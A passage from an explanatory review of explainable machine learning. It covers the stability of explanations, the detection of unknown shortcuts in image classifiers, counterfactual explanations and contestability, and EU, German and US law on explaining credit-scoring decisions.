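(largest curvature of H) · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

Smaller weights and a gentler curve therefore make gradient explanations more stable. The paper combines adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. Other researchers had found that adversarially robust networks have gradients that are easier for people to interpret.

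A stable explanation does not show that a model is sound, because the adversarially trained convolutional networks in Moayeri and colleagues' tests relied unusually heavily on the image background.

### Simple enough to explain but not to read

The theorems support an informal conjecture by Günther and colleagues that a model has useful explanations for all its decisions only if it is already simple. Jessica Hullman (2023), in *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it*, describes a talk in which Ulrike von Luxburg, one of Günther's colleagues, gave an early version of this argument. Von Luxburg compared explanation to clustering, which sorts data into natural groups. Researchers once wanted guarantees for clustering programs, but the guarantees required such strong assumptions that anyone could have seen the groups by looking at the data.

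The talk's example was an extension of SHAP that also scores combinations of features. For the cow detector, it would assign the 0.55 to the pair of cow and grass instead of splitting it between them. Such scores reproduce a model exactly if they cover combinations as large as any the model uses. But 30 features in combinations of up to three require 4,525 scores, and a deep network may use far larger combinations. In that case, ordinary SHAP scores average over a very large number of effects.

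Rudin concludes that people should use a simple model and read it directly. This may not be the only option left, because a model's behavior can be simple even when the model is too complex to read. The output of a network with a million weights may change smoothly enough for a gradient to be informative about nearby inputs. Explanations could be most useful for such models, provided the recipient knows that the output changes smoothly.

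### Explanation cards

Recipients of an explanation usually cannot check how stable it is or which conclusions it supports, but the company that built the model often can. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) therefore want providers to deliver each explanation with a card that states both.

In one example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old applicant who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough. She plans to earn $5,000 more a year, save it, and apply again at 34. She is assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that neither her age nor her higher income will lead to another refusal. She may also assume that the same advice holds for people like her. The bank's statement guarantees none of this, because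 it describes only one imaginary applicant, who is 32, earns $50,000 and has $14,000 in her account.

The team made a sample card for a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card recommends that an applicant open a savings account with at least 100 DM. This advice holds only if she does not open a checking account. Her housing and other credits make no difference, but changes in other features, such as her job or number of dependents, could alter the decision. The same advice applies to similar applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and savings below 100 DM.

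These additions make the counterfactual informative in the sense of the theorems. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative if the favourable decision holds throughout some box around it, or if the suggested change works for everyone in some box around the applicant. If neither is true, it is uninformative. The card also has to state the size of the box, because a box one dollar wide would satisfy the theorem but be too small to be useful. An applicant of 26 still can't tell from the sample card whether the advice will hold when she turns 27.

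The card for SHAP, which is more technical, is for a doctor whose 43-year-old patient has a SHAP score of −0.22 for age in a model of heart disease. Even if a plot of many patients' age scores rises with age, the doctor can't conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk if he were older, because changing his age can also change his other scores. If ten more years raised his score for age by 0.2 but lowered his score for chest pain during exercise by 0.3, his predicted risk would fall by 0.1. The team found a patient for whom the plot and the prediction moved in opposite directions.

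To detect such cases, the program varies the age of each of the 50 patients most similar to this one and records how the prediction changes. The card shows the largest and smallest changes as two dotted lines around the plot. If the lines are close together, the doctor can use the plot as a guide to the model's behaviour for similar patients. If they are far apart, the card includes a warning that the plot does not show how the prediction changes with age.

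A theorem connects this to additive models. If each feature's SHAP score has an average variance of at most ε among nearby patients with the same value of that feature, then some additive model matches the real one in that region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features. With ten features and scores that typically vary by 0.01, the typical error is at most 0.1. That is a rather loose guarantee for a predicted probability, and it gets looser with every added feature.

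Much of the useful information on these cards comes from extra tests rather than the original explanation. The dotted lines, for example, come from changing the patient's age and rerunning the model, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Finding a stable box is easy for a shallow tree, whose rules define the boxes, but for a large network it can take exponential time, as any broad search can. A provider may then be able to offer only a probabilistic guarantee, or one for a very small region.

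A card also describes only the model that exists when the provider writes the card. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that in 68% of 77 public datasets, retraining a boosted-tree model on the same data with a different random seed changed which feature SHAP ranked highest. According to the paper, this happens because chance can decide which of several strongly correlated features the model uses. An applicant who spends two years following a card's advice may find that the bank has since retrained its model, and would need the bank to promise that the old advice still counts.

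Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether cards prevent misunderstandings. They leave user studies to future work, including studies of which conclusions people draw from explanations without a card. The loan card is short enough that an applicant could probably follow it. A doctor reading the SHAP card has to interpret a scatter plot, a fitted curve and two dotted lines for each feature, and the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment did not reliably benefit from a much simpler display.

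## Whether explanations can find a shortcut nobody suspected

Testing a suspected cue is easy, but coming up with the suspicion is much harder. Nauta and colleagues suspected the coloured patches in skin images, so they pasted one in and saw the diagnosis change. Unlike a loan applicant, who knows which decision she wants explained, a developer checking a new classifier for shortcuts doesn't know which images to examine or what to look for in them.

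A heatmap can highlight a copyright tag only if the image contains one. About a fifth of the horse pictures in Lapuschkin and colleagues' collection had a tag, so ten horse pictures chosen at random would include at least one tag 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If only 1% had a tag, the chance would be just under 10%, and someone who looked at ten heatmaps would probably see nothing wrong.

Some cues, like the contrast of a scanner's images, are not in any particular part of the image. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied the usually invisible traces that cameras and image processing leave in the pixels. These traces can correlate with a picture's subject. For example, online photographs with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

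To see whether networks learn such links, the team assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG compression settings and varied how often its training images used that setting. When the link was strong, the network became less accurate on the original test images and more accurate on test images compressed by the same rule. A heatmap would be little help here, because the compression affects both the object and the background.

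### Models with planted faults

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much explanations help when the user does not know the shortcut. They used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. To create a shortcut, they altered the training images of one class in each dataset by adding a hospital tag or stripes, or by blurring the background.

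They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. The spurious score for a signal and its class j is

P(model predicts j after the signal is added | model did not predict j before)

A model with a score above 0.85 counted as faulty. A normal model had to score below 0.1 for every signal and every class. The team compared explanations of the two kinds of model using three measures:

- Known signal: how closely the faulty model's explanations, for images with the signal, match an ideal explanation that highlights only the signal. High values are good.
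- Cause for concern: how similar the two models' explanations are for images without the signal. High values are bad, because nothing in the explanations would alert the user.
- False alarm: how similar the two models' explanations are for images with the signal. High values are bad, because the normal model would look faulty too.

For heatmaps of hand X-rays, the team measured visual similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of an image.

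| Method | Tag: known | Tag: concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known | Blur: concern | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

Heatmaps highlighted the tag fairly well when it was in the image, and results for the stripes were similar. They mostly failed to show the blur, but this result is less certain than the one for the tag because an appendix gives much higher figures for the blur, from 0.49 to 0.92, apparently for the same measure. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the tag best but also had the highest false-alarm value, which makes sense because it often behaves like an edge detector. The moderate false-alarm values for the other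 methods fit Clark and colleagues' later finding that heatmaps highlight a watermark whether or not the network has learned to use it.

The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of clean images do not reveal the fault, but a value of 0.37 on their scale means that the two models' heatmaps looked only weakly alike. We can't tell whether that is unusual without knowing how similar the heatmaps of two normal models trained from different random starts would be. The conclusion is still plausible, because a developer with one model has no normal version to compare it with, and an odd-looking heatmap of a clean X-ray would not lead them to suspect a hospital tag.

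The team also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user chooses. When they tested for the tag and the stripes, TCAV detected both, with fewer false alarms than heatmaps, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they could not distinguish the faulty models from the normal ones. They also tried having a program propose the concepts by cutting the images into segments. This isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

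Influence functions explain a decision by ranking the training images by how much each one affected it. For a test image with the tag, a faulty model's top-ranked training images tended to have the tag too. But to find the shortcut this way, a user has to choose a tagged test image and notice what the top-ranked images have in common. A standard quality check measures the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's true class. That share improved for the faulty models, so the check could give a developer false confidence.

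### A study of 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model. The team randomly chose which participants to tell about possible spurious signals. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
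|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who had not been warned did not clearly reject the faulty models, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Among those who had been warned, only the TCAV group did. The heatmaps may have had some effect, since people who saw them rated the faulty models 3, one point lower than the normal ones. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a developer who feels neutral about a model may well release it.

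Most of the students in Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf experiment named the background, but their task was easier because the snow was in the pictures they saw. Adebayo and colleagues' cause-for-concern test is at the other extreme, since it assumes that the user never sees an image with the signal. Someone who can inspect the training data will often be between the two. SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps, found the padding around aeroplanes because the padding was in the pictures.

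### Looking in the training images

One solution to the problem of the missing tag is to look for it where the model learned it. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a decision to particular regions of particular training images. They first score each training image by

S = cos(∇L(test image), ∇L(training image))

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. If the two gradients point the same way, a small training step that lowers the loss on the training image also lowers it on the test image. They then compute how S changes with each pixel of the training image and draw the result as a heatmap.

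Bacha and George tested explanations on a network that distinguishes sheep from cows, after adding a red square to training pictures of sheep. The network often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such mistake, the Grad-CAM heatmap highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal the cause. The training images that most influenced the prediction were sheep with the red square, and their heatmaps highlighted the square. As Bacha and George added the square to more of the training images, the network relied on it more and the heatmaps gave it more importance.

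A test on small photographs supports the method more generally. The team kept only the 20% of pixels in a training image that the method ranked highest and trained the network for one more step. On average, the loss on the test image fell by 0.08, whereas it rose by 0.08 when they kept a random 20% of pixels instead.

This answers part of Adebayo and colleagues' objection, because the test image did not need to contain the shortcut. But Bacha and George planted the square themselves, and a bold red square is easy to recognise as a fault. They also explained an ordinary mistake, in which the network took a sheep for a dog. The training images that contributed most to the mistake were one of a dalmatian and one of a dog and a sheep together. Identifying these images is useful for debugging, but it isn't an example of finding a shortcut.

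### Describing in words what excites a class

Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, need neither the training images nor access to the inside of the model. Their program searches for descriptions of pictures that the classifier assigns to a chosen class:

1. A text-to-image model draws a picture from a short description.
2. The classifier returns the probability of the class.
3. One language model suggests how to change the description, based on whether the probability is rising and how high it is.
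4. Another language model rewrites the description, and the cycle repeats up to 1,000 times.
5. The program keeps the individual words that produce the highest probabilities.

On Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the search produced "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. The team used such words to sort the training pictures into groups, then retrained the classifier to do well on every group. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% for standard training and 89.9% for retraining with the true groups. The shortcut was already well known, and the search began from "a picture of a bird".

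Carnemolla and colleagues also tested standard ImageNet classifiers, in which they had planted no shortcuts. One classifier often predicted "snorkel" for pictures of water, waves or sea animals. Another predicted "space bar" for scenes of typing, whether or not the key was visible, and "library" for classrooms. Predictions of an object that is absent from the picture are direct evidence that context can trigger the class. But the paper gives only examples, so it is unclear how often the search finds a real shortcut. The researchers also took half of their 30 classes from earlier work that had marked them as prone to spurious features.

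A strange description could also come from a failed search. For "howler monkey", the search did not settle on a good description, probably because the classifier uses textures in the foliage that are hard to put into words. The method is also slow, taking just over four hours for each class at about 15 seconds a step on two powerful processors.

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, use a language model to run experiments. The model proposes a cue, generates or edits pictures to test it, and states a conclusion. The program then creates new pictures with and without the cue. If the classifier's scores do not differ as predicted, the language model gets the results and tries again. The process usually takes two to four rounds in total.

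Researchers built 130 models with 18 types of planted reliance, including a bird detector that gives higher scores on beaches. When the reliance was strong, another language model judged the program's description closer to the truth than a rival method's in about 60% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no advantage. The program found both cues in four of the five models that required two cues together, but in only one of the five where either cue was enough, perhaps because it stopped after finding the first.

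Li and colleagues also report that models relied on cues nobody had planted or previously described. CLIP recognised scientists partly by traditional laboratories and teachers by classrooms. YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, gave pedestrians higher scores when there was a crosswalk. The team checked these findings on generated pictures with and without the cue, which is stronger evidence than a heatmap alone.

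However, the program did worse when the planted reliance ran against a stereotype, as in an apron detector that responds more to men. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's own biases limit what it proposes. The program may therefore be best at finding shortcuts that a thoughtful person would also have suspected. Ravuru and Srivastava's procedure for text, which also uses a language model to propose cues, mostly rediscovered known ones, such as words shared by the two sentences being compared. Still, on a collection of online comments, its patterns helped a toxicity classifier reach 70.1% accuracy on the worst group without people's labels for the groups mentioned, the same accuracy as a method that used those labels.

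### Learning from the model's mistakes

Other methods look for what a classifier's errors have in common. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) send training images that the network classifies correctly to an "easy" branch and the rest to a "hard" branch. They train a separate output for each branch and can then divide the branches again. They reason that networks learn simple shortcuts early, so their first mistakes should mostly be on images that break the shortcut.

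Suppose a share ρ of the images have the usual pairing of class and background, and the network predicts the class that goes with the background in all but a share ε of cases. Then the share of unusual pairings among its errors is

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, unusual pairings make up 5% of the images but 72% of the errors. If ε is 0.2 because the task is difficult in other ways, they make up only 17% of the errors, and someone looking through the hard branch might not notice them.

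In tests, the hard branches received 82% of the landbirds on water, 73% of the blond men in a set of celebrity faces where blond hair is associated with women, and 47% of the benign skin lesions without a coloured patch. Garg and colleagues tested only benchmarks with known shortcuts.

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look inside the network at its mistakes. They divide the activity of one layer into about ten concepts and then change the activity slightly in the direction that corrects each mistake. If the network missed a waterbird because there was no water, the correction should switch on a concept for water. If it mistook a landbird on water for a waterbird, the correction should switch that concept off. A concept's score is

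½ · (net share of missed cases in which it switches on + net share of false detections in which it switches off)

On Waterbirds, concepts with high scores mostly responded to the background. Suppressing them raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background by up to 17.9 percentage points without retraining. On the celebrity faces, where the known shortcut is gender, suppression raised worst-case accuracy by up to 10.4 points, but the concepts correlated only weakly with gender. They may represent some other shortcut, or the method may not separate gender well from other features. Again, the team used only benchmarks with known shortcuts.

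Both approaches need images in which the background doesn't match the type of bird. If every landbird in the collection were on land and every waterbird on water, a classifier that used only the background would make no mistakes that revealed it was doing so.

### Comparing a classifier with a robust one

Dammu and Shah (2023), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, compare the features a classifier used with those it should have used. For each class, they train a small model to predict whether the classifier gets an image wrong, using the activity and gradients in the classifier's last image layer. They treat the features that matter to this model as robust and draw them as a heatmap. If this heatmap differs enough from the classifier's Grad-CAM heatmap, their method flags the image.

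Dammu and Shah planted no shortcuts. On ImageNet, the program flagged pictures in which the classifier seemed to recognise racquets by the tennis court and trains by the tracks. Some of the similar pictures it then retrieved contained no visible train. But it flagged 35% to 40% of the images in each test collection, and nobody has measured how many of these flags were correct. They leave that to future work with human raters. They also acknowledge that if a collection has no counterexamples to a shortcut, the extra model may treat the shortcut as robust.

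### Deciding which cues are illegitimate

None of these programs can settle whether relying on a cue is a fault. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that researchers use four standards for calling a correlation spurious. They ask whether it is relevant to the task, whether it holds on new data, whether a person would use it and whether using it does harm. A cue can pass some of these tests and fail others. Crosswalks are relevant to finding pedestrians, and people use them too. But a car must also detect people who cross elsewhere, and giving them a lower score could be dangerous.

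Automatic discovery still leaves people to judge the cues it finds, but judging a named cue is much easier than thinking of it. A road-safety engineer may never have thought to test whether a classifier relies on crosswalks but can see at once why that matters. Li and colleagues likewise leave practitioners to decide whether a reliance is harmful. This division of labour works only if the list of cues is short and mostly correct, which Dammu and Shah have yet to show for theirs.

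Developers can also measure, rather than judge, whether a cue holds on new data by testing the classifier where the link between cue and label is broken, as in background-swap tests. This works even for cues that people cannot see. Stojnić and colleagues recompressed images to test for JPEG traces, and found that training a correction against those traces also made models less sensitive to traces it had not targeted. Developers may therefore be able to weaken some shortcuts before anyone has identified them.

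## What a person judged by a model must be told

An applicant whom a lender turns down usually can't rerun the classifier or search its training data, as a developer looking for shortcuts can, so she depends on what the lender tells her. Courts, legislators and researchers disagree about what that should be.

Suppose a lender calculates

score = income + 2 · savings − 5 · cards

with income and savings in thousands of dollars and "cards" as the number of credit cards. It approves anyone who scores at least 50. One applicant earns $40,000, has saved $6,000 and holds two cards. Her score is 40 + 12 − 10 = 42, and the lender refuses her. She might want any of five things:

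| What she might be owed | What the lender would tell her |
|---|---|
| The calculation | The formula, her entries and the cutoff of 50 |
| The main reasons | "Low savings", or perhaps "low income" |
| How each kind of data counted | A dollar of savings counts twice as much as a dollar of income, and each card costs five points |
| What would have changed the result | An income of $48,000 would have been enough |
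| A justification of the rule | Why the number of cards should count at all |

This lender's calculation is short enough to give her, and she could work out the next three answers from it with little help. If the lender used a network with a million weights, the calculation would be useless to her, though an expert acting for her could still test the network.

*Record Sufficiency* (2026) separates an explanation, which describes how a decision arose, from a justification, which gives reasons that make the decision acceptable. It cites Henin and Le Métayer, who argue that a decision system needs a justification in order to be legitimate. The lender could publish its whole formula and still have no good reason for counting credit cards.

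### The smallest change that reverses the decision

The fourth answer in the table is a counterfactual explanation, which tells a person what would have changed the result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to inform people without showing them the model. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) calls this a particular attraction, since a program can find counterfactuals without examining the model's inner workings.

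Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, write the search as an optimisation:

minimise cost(δ), subject to h(x + δ) = "approve"

Here x is the applicant's data, δ is the change and h is the classifier. The cost measures how large or difficult the change is. Wachter and colleagues divided the change in each feature by the feature's typical spread and added up the results. Suppose the typical spread is $10,000 for income, $4,000 for savings and one for cards. The applicant needs eight more points, and she could get them in several ways:

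| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Earn $8,000 more | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| Save $4,000 more | 4/4 = 1.0 |
| Save $1,500 more and close one card | 1.5/4 + 1 = 1.375 |
| Close both cards | 2 |

The program would therefore report to her that an income of $48,000 would have been enough. If it measured the size of a change in plain dollars, it would recommend saving $4,000 instead.

Many programs use a version without a strict condition, because it is easier to solve with gradients. They minimise

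loss(h(x + δ), target) + λ · cost(δ)

where λ sets how much the cost matters. For the applicant, the loss could be the squared distance between her new score and 50. With λ = 1, the best solution is to earn $7,950 more, which gives a score of 49.95 and another refusal. The program has to lower λ or check its answer before anyone relies on it.

Finding the nearest counterfactual is fast for a formula like this one. Artelt and colleagues report that it is also fast for decision trees and for classifiers in which each feature always pushes the prediction the same way. For most other kinds of model, and for combinations of several models, the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. They prove that in some settings it is hard even to find a change within a fixed factor of the smallest one.

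### Which change, and whether it helps

The applicant has many counterfactuals, and the nearest one may not suit her. She may be unable to get a raise of $8,000 but able to close two cards in an afternoon. There may also be more than one nearest counterfactual, as Günther and colleagues point out. If the typical spread of savings were $5,000, saving $4,000 more would also have a distance of 0.8, the same as the raise. Someone with an interest in the outcome can choose the most flattering of several correct explanations.

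Giving the applicant several options would help, but each option assumes that nothing else about her changes and that the lender keeps the same model. Artelt and colleagues describe a stricter search, which accepts only changes that would lead to approval under every version of the model the lender might plausibly use later. If the lender might raise its cutoff to 52, she would be told that she needs an income of $50,000, which is a safer target but harder to reach.

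A change can also improve the score without making her more likely to repay. She could borrow $4,000 from her sister, put it in her savings account and reach 50 points. The lender would then approve someone with the same income and an extra debt. The usual optimisation does not distinguish this loan from real saving, because it contains no information about causes. Programs that use a causal model could distinguish them, but Artelt and colleagues note that such models are often unknown.

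### Showing that a refusal was wrong

All this advice assumes that the lender judged her correctly. If she thinks it didn't, she wants grounds to challenge the decision. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish recourse, which means acting on such advice to get a better decision, from contestability, which means being able to challenge the decision itself. They argue that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors do not give her enough to overturn a decision.

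Their argument holds the lender to its own goals by comparing three decisions about the same person:

- With perfect foresight, the lender would approve her if she was going to repay.
- With perfect statistics, it would approve her if the true probability of repayment for people with her features was above some threshold τ.
- In practice, it approves her if the model's estimate of that probability, based on the data on file, is above τ.

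Her case is strongest if the actual decision differs from the first, and still good if it differs from the second. An explanation and common sense are usually not enough to establish either.

An applicant with a score of 49.9 might be told that another $100 of income would have been enough for approval. She could object that nobody's ability to repay depends on $100. If she and an otherwise identical applicant with $100 more income deserve the same decision, one of the two decisions is wrong, but the mistake may be approving the other applicant. Some sharp differences in treatment are also legitimate. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old, only one of whom can legally take out a loan. Any lender with a cutoff will treat some nearly identical people differently, however good its statistics are.

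LIME gives her weaker grounds for contesting the refusal. Suppose its weights imply that asking for a larger loan would improve her chances. If that is absurd, and LIME's linear model fits well enough, the classifier's estimates must be wrong for some inputs close to hers. But the error may not change the decision about her. If the classifier estimates a 40% chance of repayment, the true figure is 45%, and the lender requires 60%, she would be refused either way. An anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb can show at most that the classifier decides wrongly on some inputs close to hers. Since most models make some errors, the lender can admit this one and still refuse her.

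Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that bear on her own case. One is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender could have trained 100 similarly accurate models by the same procedure, and 70 would refuse her while 30 would approve her. At least 30 of the models are wrong, whichever decision is correct, so a lender that picks one at random has at least a 30% chance of error.

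The 30% is the share of the 100 models that would have approved her, not the chance that her refusal is wrong. If refusal is correct, those 30 models are wrong. Agreement among all 100 would also be weak evidence that the decision was right, since they could all rely on the same shortcut. But a split does show that her result depended on an arbitrary choice, such as a random seed, and that seems a good reason for a person to review her case.

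The case is simpler when the data is wrong. If the applicant has saved $11,000 and the lender recorded $6,000, her correct score is 52 and the lender should have approved her. To discover this, she has to see the data on file and find out what the model would decide with the right figure. Freiesleben and colleagues would therefore let people try a limited number of alternative inputs. A lender that trusts its model can hardly dispute the decision it gives for the correct data.

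A loan applicant may also have evidence that the model never considers, such as a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering extra evidence doesn't lead a lender to make more mistakes on average, provided it uses all the evidence perfectly. Real lenders must judge how much a job contract matters, and applicants will mostly submit evidence in their favour. Freiesleben and colleagues leave to future work cases in which the lender's and applicant's interests conflict.

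The argument by Freiesleben and colleagues is convincing when the goal is to reverse one decision. An explanation can still point the applicant to a possible error, such as a payment listed as missed that she actually made. It can also show that the lender uses information it shouldn't, which gives her an ethical ground for a challenge. They deliberately set aside ethical grounds.

### "Meaningful information" in European law

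Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions under Article 22, which a machine makes alone and which have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Where the GDPR permits such decisions, Article 22(3) normally gives people the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. The GDPR does not name a method of explanation, and only the non-binding Recital 71 mentions an explanation of the particular decision.

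The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023, in case C-634/21, that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision. Credit bureaus had long argued that they only supply the score and that the bank makes the decision. Bloomberg Law's *EU Court Delivers Blow to Consumer Credit Rating Firm Schufa* (2023) reported that the test is whether the score has "a determining role" in the bank's choice.

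A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the EU Court of Justice held on 27 February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

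The Court thus rejected disclosure of the calculation as the standard and set one that falls between explaining how the data were weighted and giving a counterfactual. It suggested that a company might satisfy the duty by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. A counterfactual could do this, and so could a small table of scores for alternative inputs. The Court did not ask for the nearest counterfactual, so a company cannot use the difficulty of finding it as an excuse. A list of SHAP scores would meet the duty less well, because it does not show how different data would have changed the result.

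NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* doubts that this reading helps consumers. The Court relied on guidance that did not necessarily require details of the algorithm. That guidance seems meant to protect trade secrets, but the Court treated it as being about what consumers can understand. An applicant who cannot understand a formula could still give it to an expert, who would have much less to test with a simple summary.

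The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally let companies withhold trade secrets. As heise's *ECJ* reports, a company that claims secrecy must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An authority could therefore examine a model that the applicant never sees.

Freiesleben and colleagues go further and argue that the GDPR already supports rights to all three kinds of evidence they describe. The right to express a point of view fits well with submitting new evidence. The claim that people may learn how other equally good models would have judged them is bolder, and the Court did not address it in Dun & Bradstreet.

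Two newer EU laws cover cases in which a person makes the final decision. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions with serious adverse effects that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. It entitles the affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This resembles the main-reasons standard but adds an account of how humans used the output. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* supports that addition, because someone contesting such a decision has to know how the human weighed the model's recommendation. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

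Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems. If those rules are delayed, it is unclear how much effect Article 86 would have before they apply.

The revised Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, is more specific about loans. If a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view and request a review. These rights together come closer to what Freiesleben and colleagues want than an explanation alone would.

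### The SCHUFA judgments

The best test of these standards so far concerns SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau. SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the German federation of consumer organisations. SCHUFA could long rely on an older ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. That ruling treated the scoring formula as a trade secret, according to the University of Oldenburg's *I don't know of any other country with such strict data protection*.

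Lower courts had started to demand more. In April 2025, LG Bayreuth, a regional court, ordered a credit bureau to state what the score would have been without each item of data. This is occlusion, and as with images, the result depends on what replaces the removed data. Without the entry for credit cards, our applicant's score is 52 if the lender assumes no cards and 42 if it assumes the usual two. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that in November 2025 an administrative court in Wiesbaden required the data protection authority to make SCHUFA explain the factors and weights behind a score of 85.96%.

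On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice ruled for SCHUFA in four appeals, I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25. It set aside the parts of the Dresden higher regional court's rulings that went against SCHUFA and sent the cases back for a new hearing. The court's reasons are much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, sets them out from the written judgments.

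When a score was decisive for a contract, SCHUFA must disclose what rating it gave each type of data, such as past payment defaults, recent credit applications and the length of a person's credit history, and how much each rating counted relative to the others. SCHUFA cannot refuse just by calling its method secret. The letters it sent the claimants in 2023 already listed a risk rating for each type, so the court wants more than a list of ratings.

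The court also made it easier to prove that a score was decisive, and it named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much of consumers. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), Beata Hubrig explains that if SCHUFA sends a company a score and the company refuses a contract soon afterwards, courts will now presume that the score was the cause. A rejected customer therefore no longer needs the company's internal records to prove the connection.

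The Dresden court must now examine which scores were decisive for each claimant. The claimants must reword two parts of their requests that the Federal Court of Justice found too vague. The Federal Court also questioned whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves and which no bank uses in its decisions.

Hubrig objects that people can learn how SCHUFA weighs their data only after they have been refused a loan or a flat. She thinks citizens should be able to check such systems before they are excluded. The GDPR partly addresses this, because people can request the data a company holds on them and have errors corrected without waiting for a refusal. But they cannot tell which errors matter most until they know the weights.

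The court adopted the third standard in the opening table, which requires an explanation of how each kind of data counted. A readable points system meets this standard directly, but a complicated model may have no single weight for a type of data. In the cow detector, more than half of the output depended on cow and grass together, and somebody had to choose how to divide that share between them. Shapley values for whole types of data could provide the numbers, but SCHUFA would also have to state the baseline and mention any important combinations.

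SCHUFA's older scores were far from a readable table, with more than 250 criteria for six industry scores, according to slides by Blasek (2025). The score SCHUFA introduced in 2026 uses twelve, according to Hubrig, who doubts that it is as transparent as SCHUFA claims. It should still be much easier to explain in the way the court requires.

Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, a new provision on scoring, took effect on 20 November 2026, a month after the judgments. Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, welcomed its aim of settling the law after the 2023 ruling but complained that the February draft would ban the use of address data without exception. Such a ban concerns whether a rule is justified, because it removes a kind of data from the score whether or not anyone asks for an explanation.

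### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person, a points table or a neural network made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days and either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

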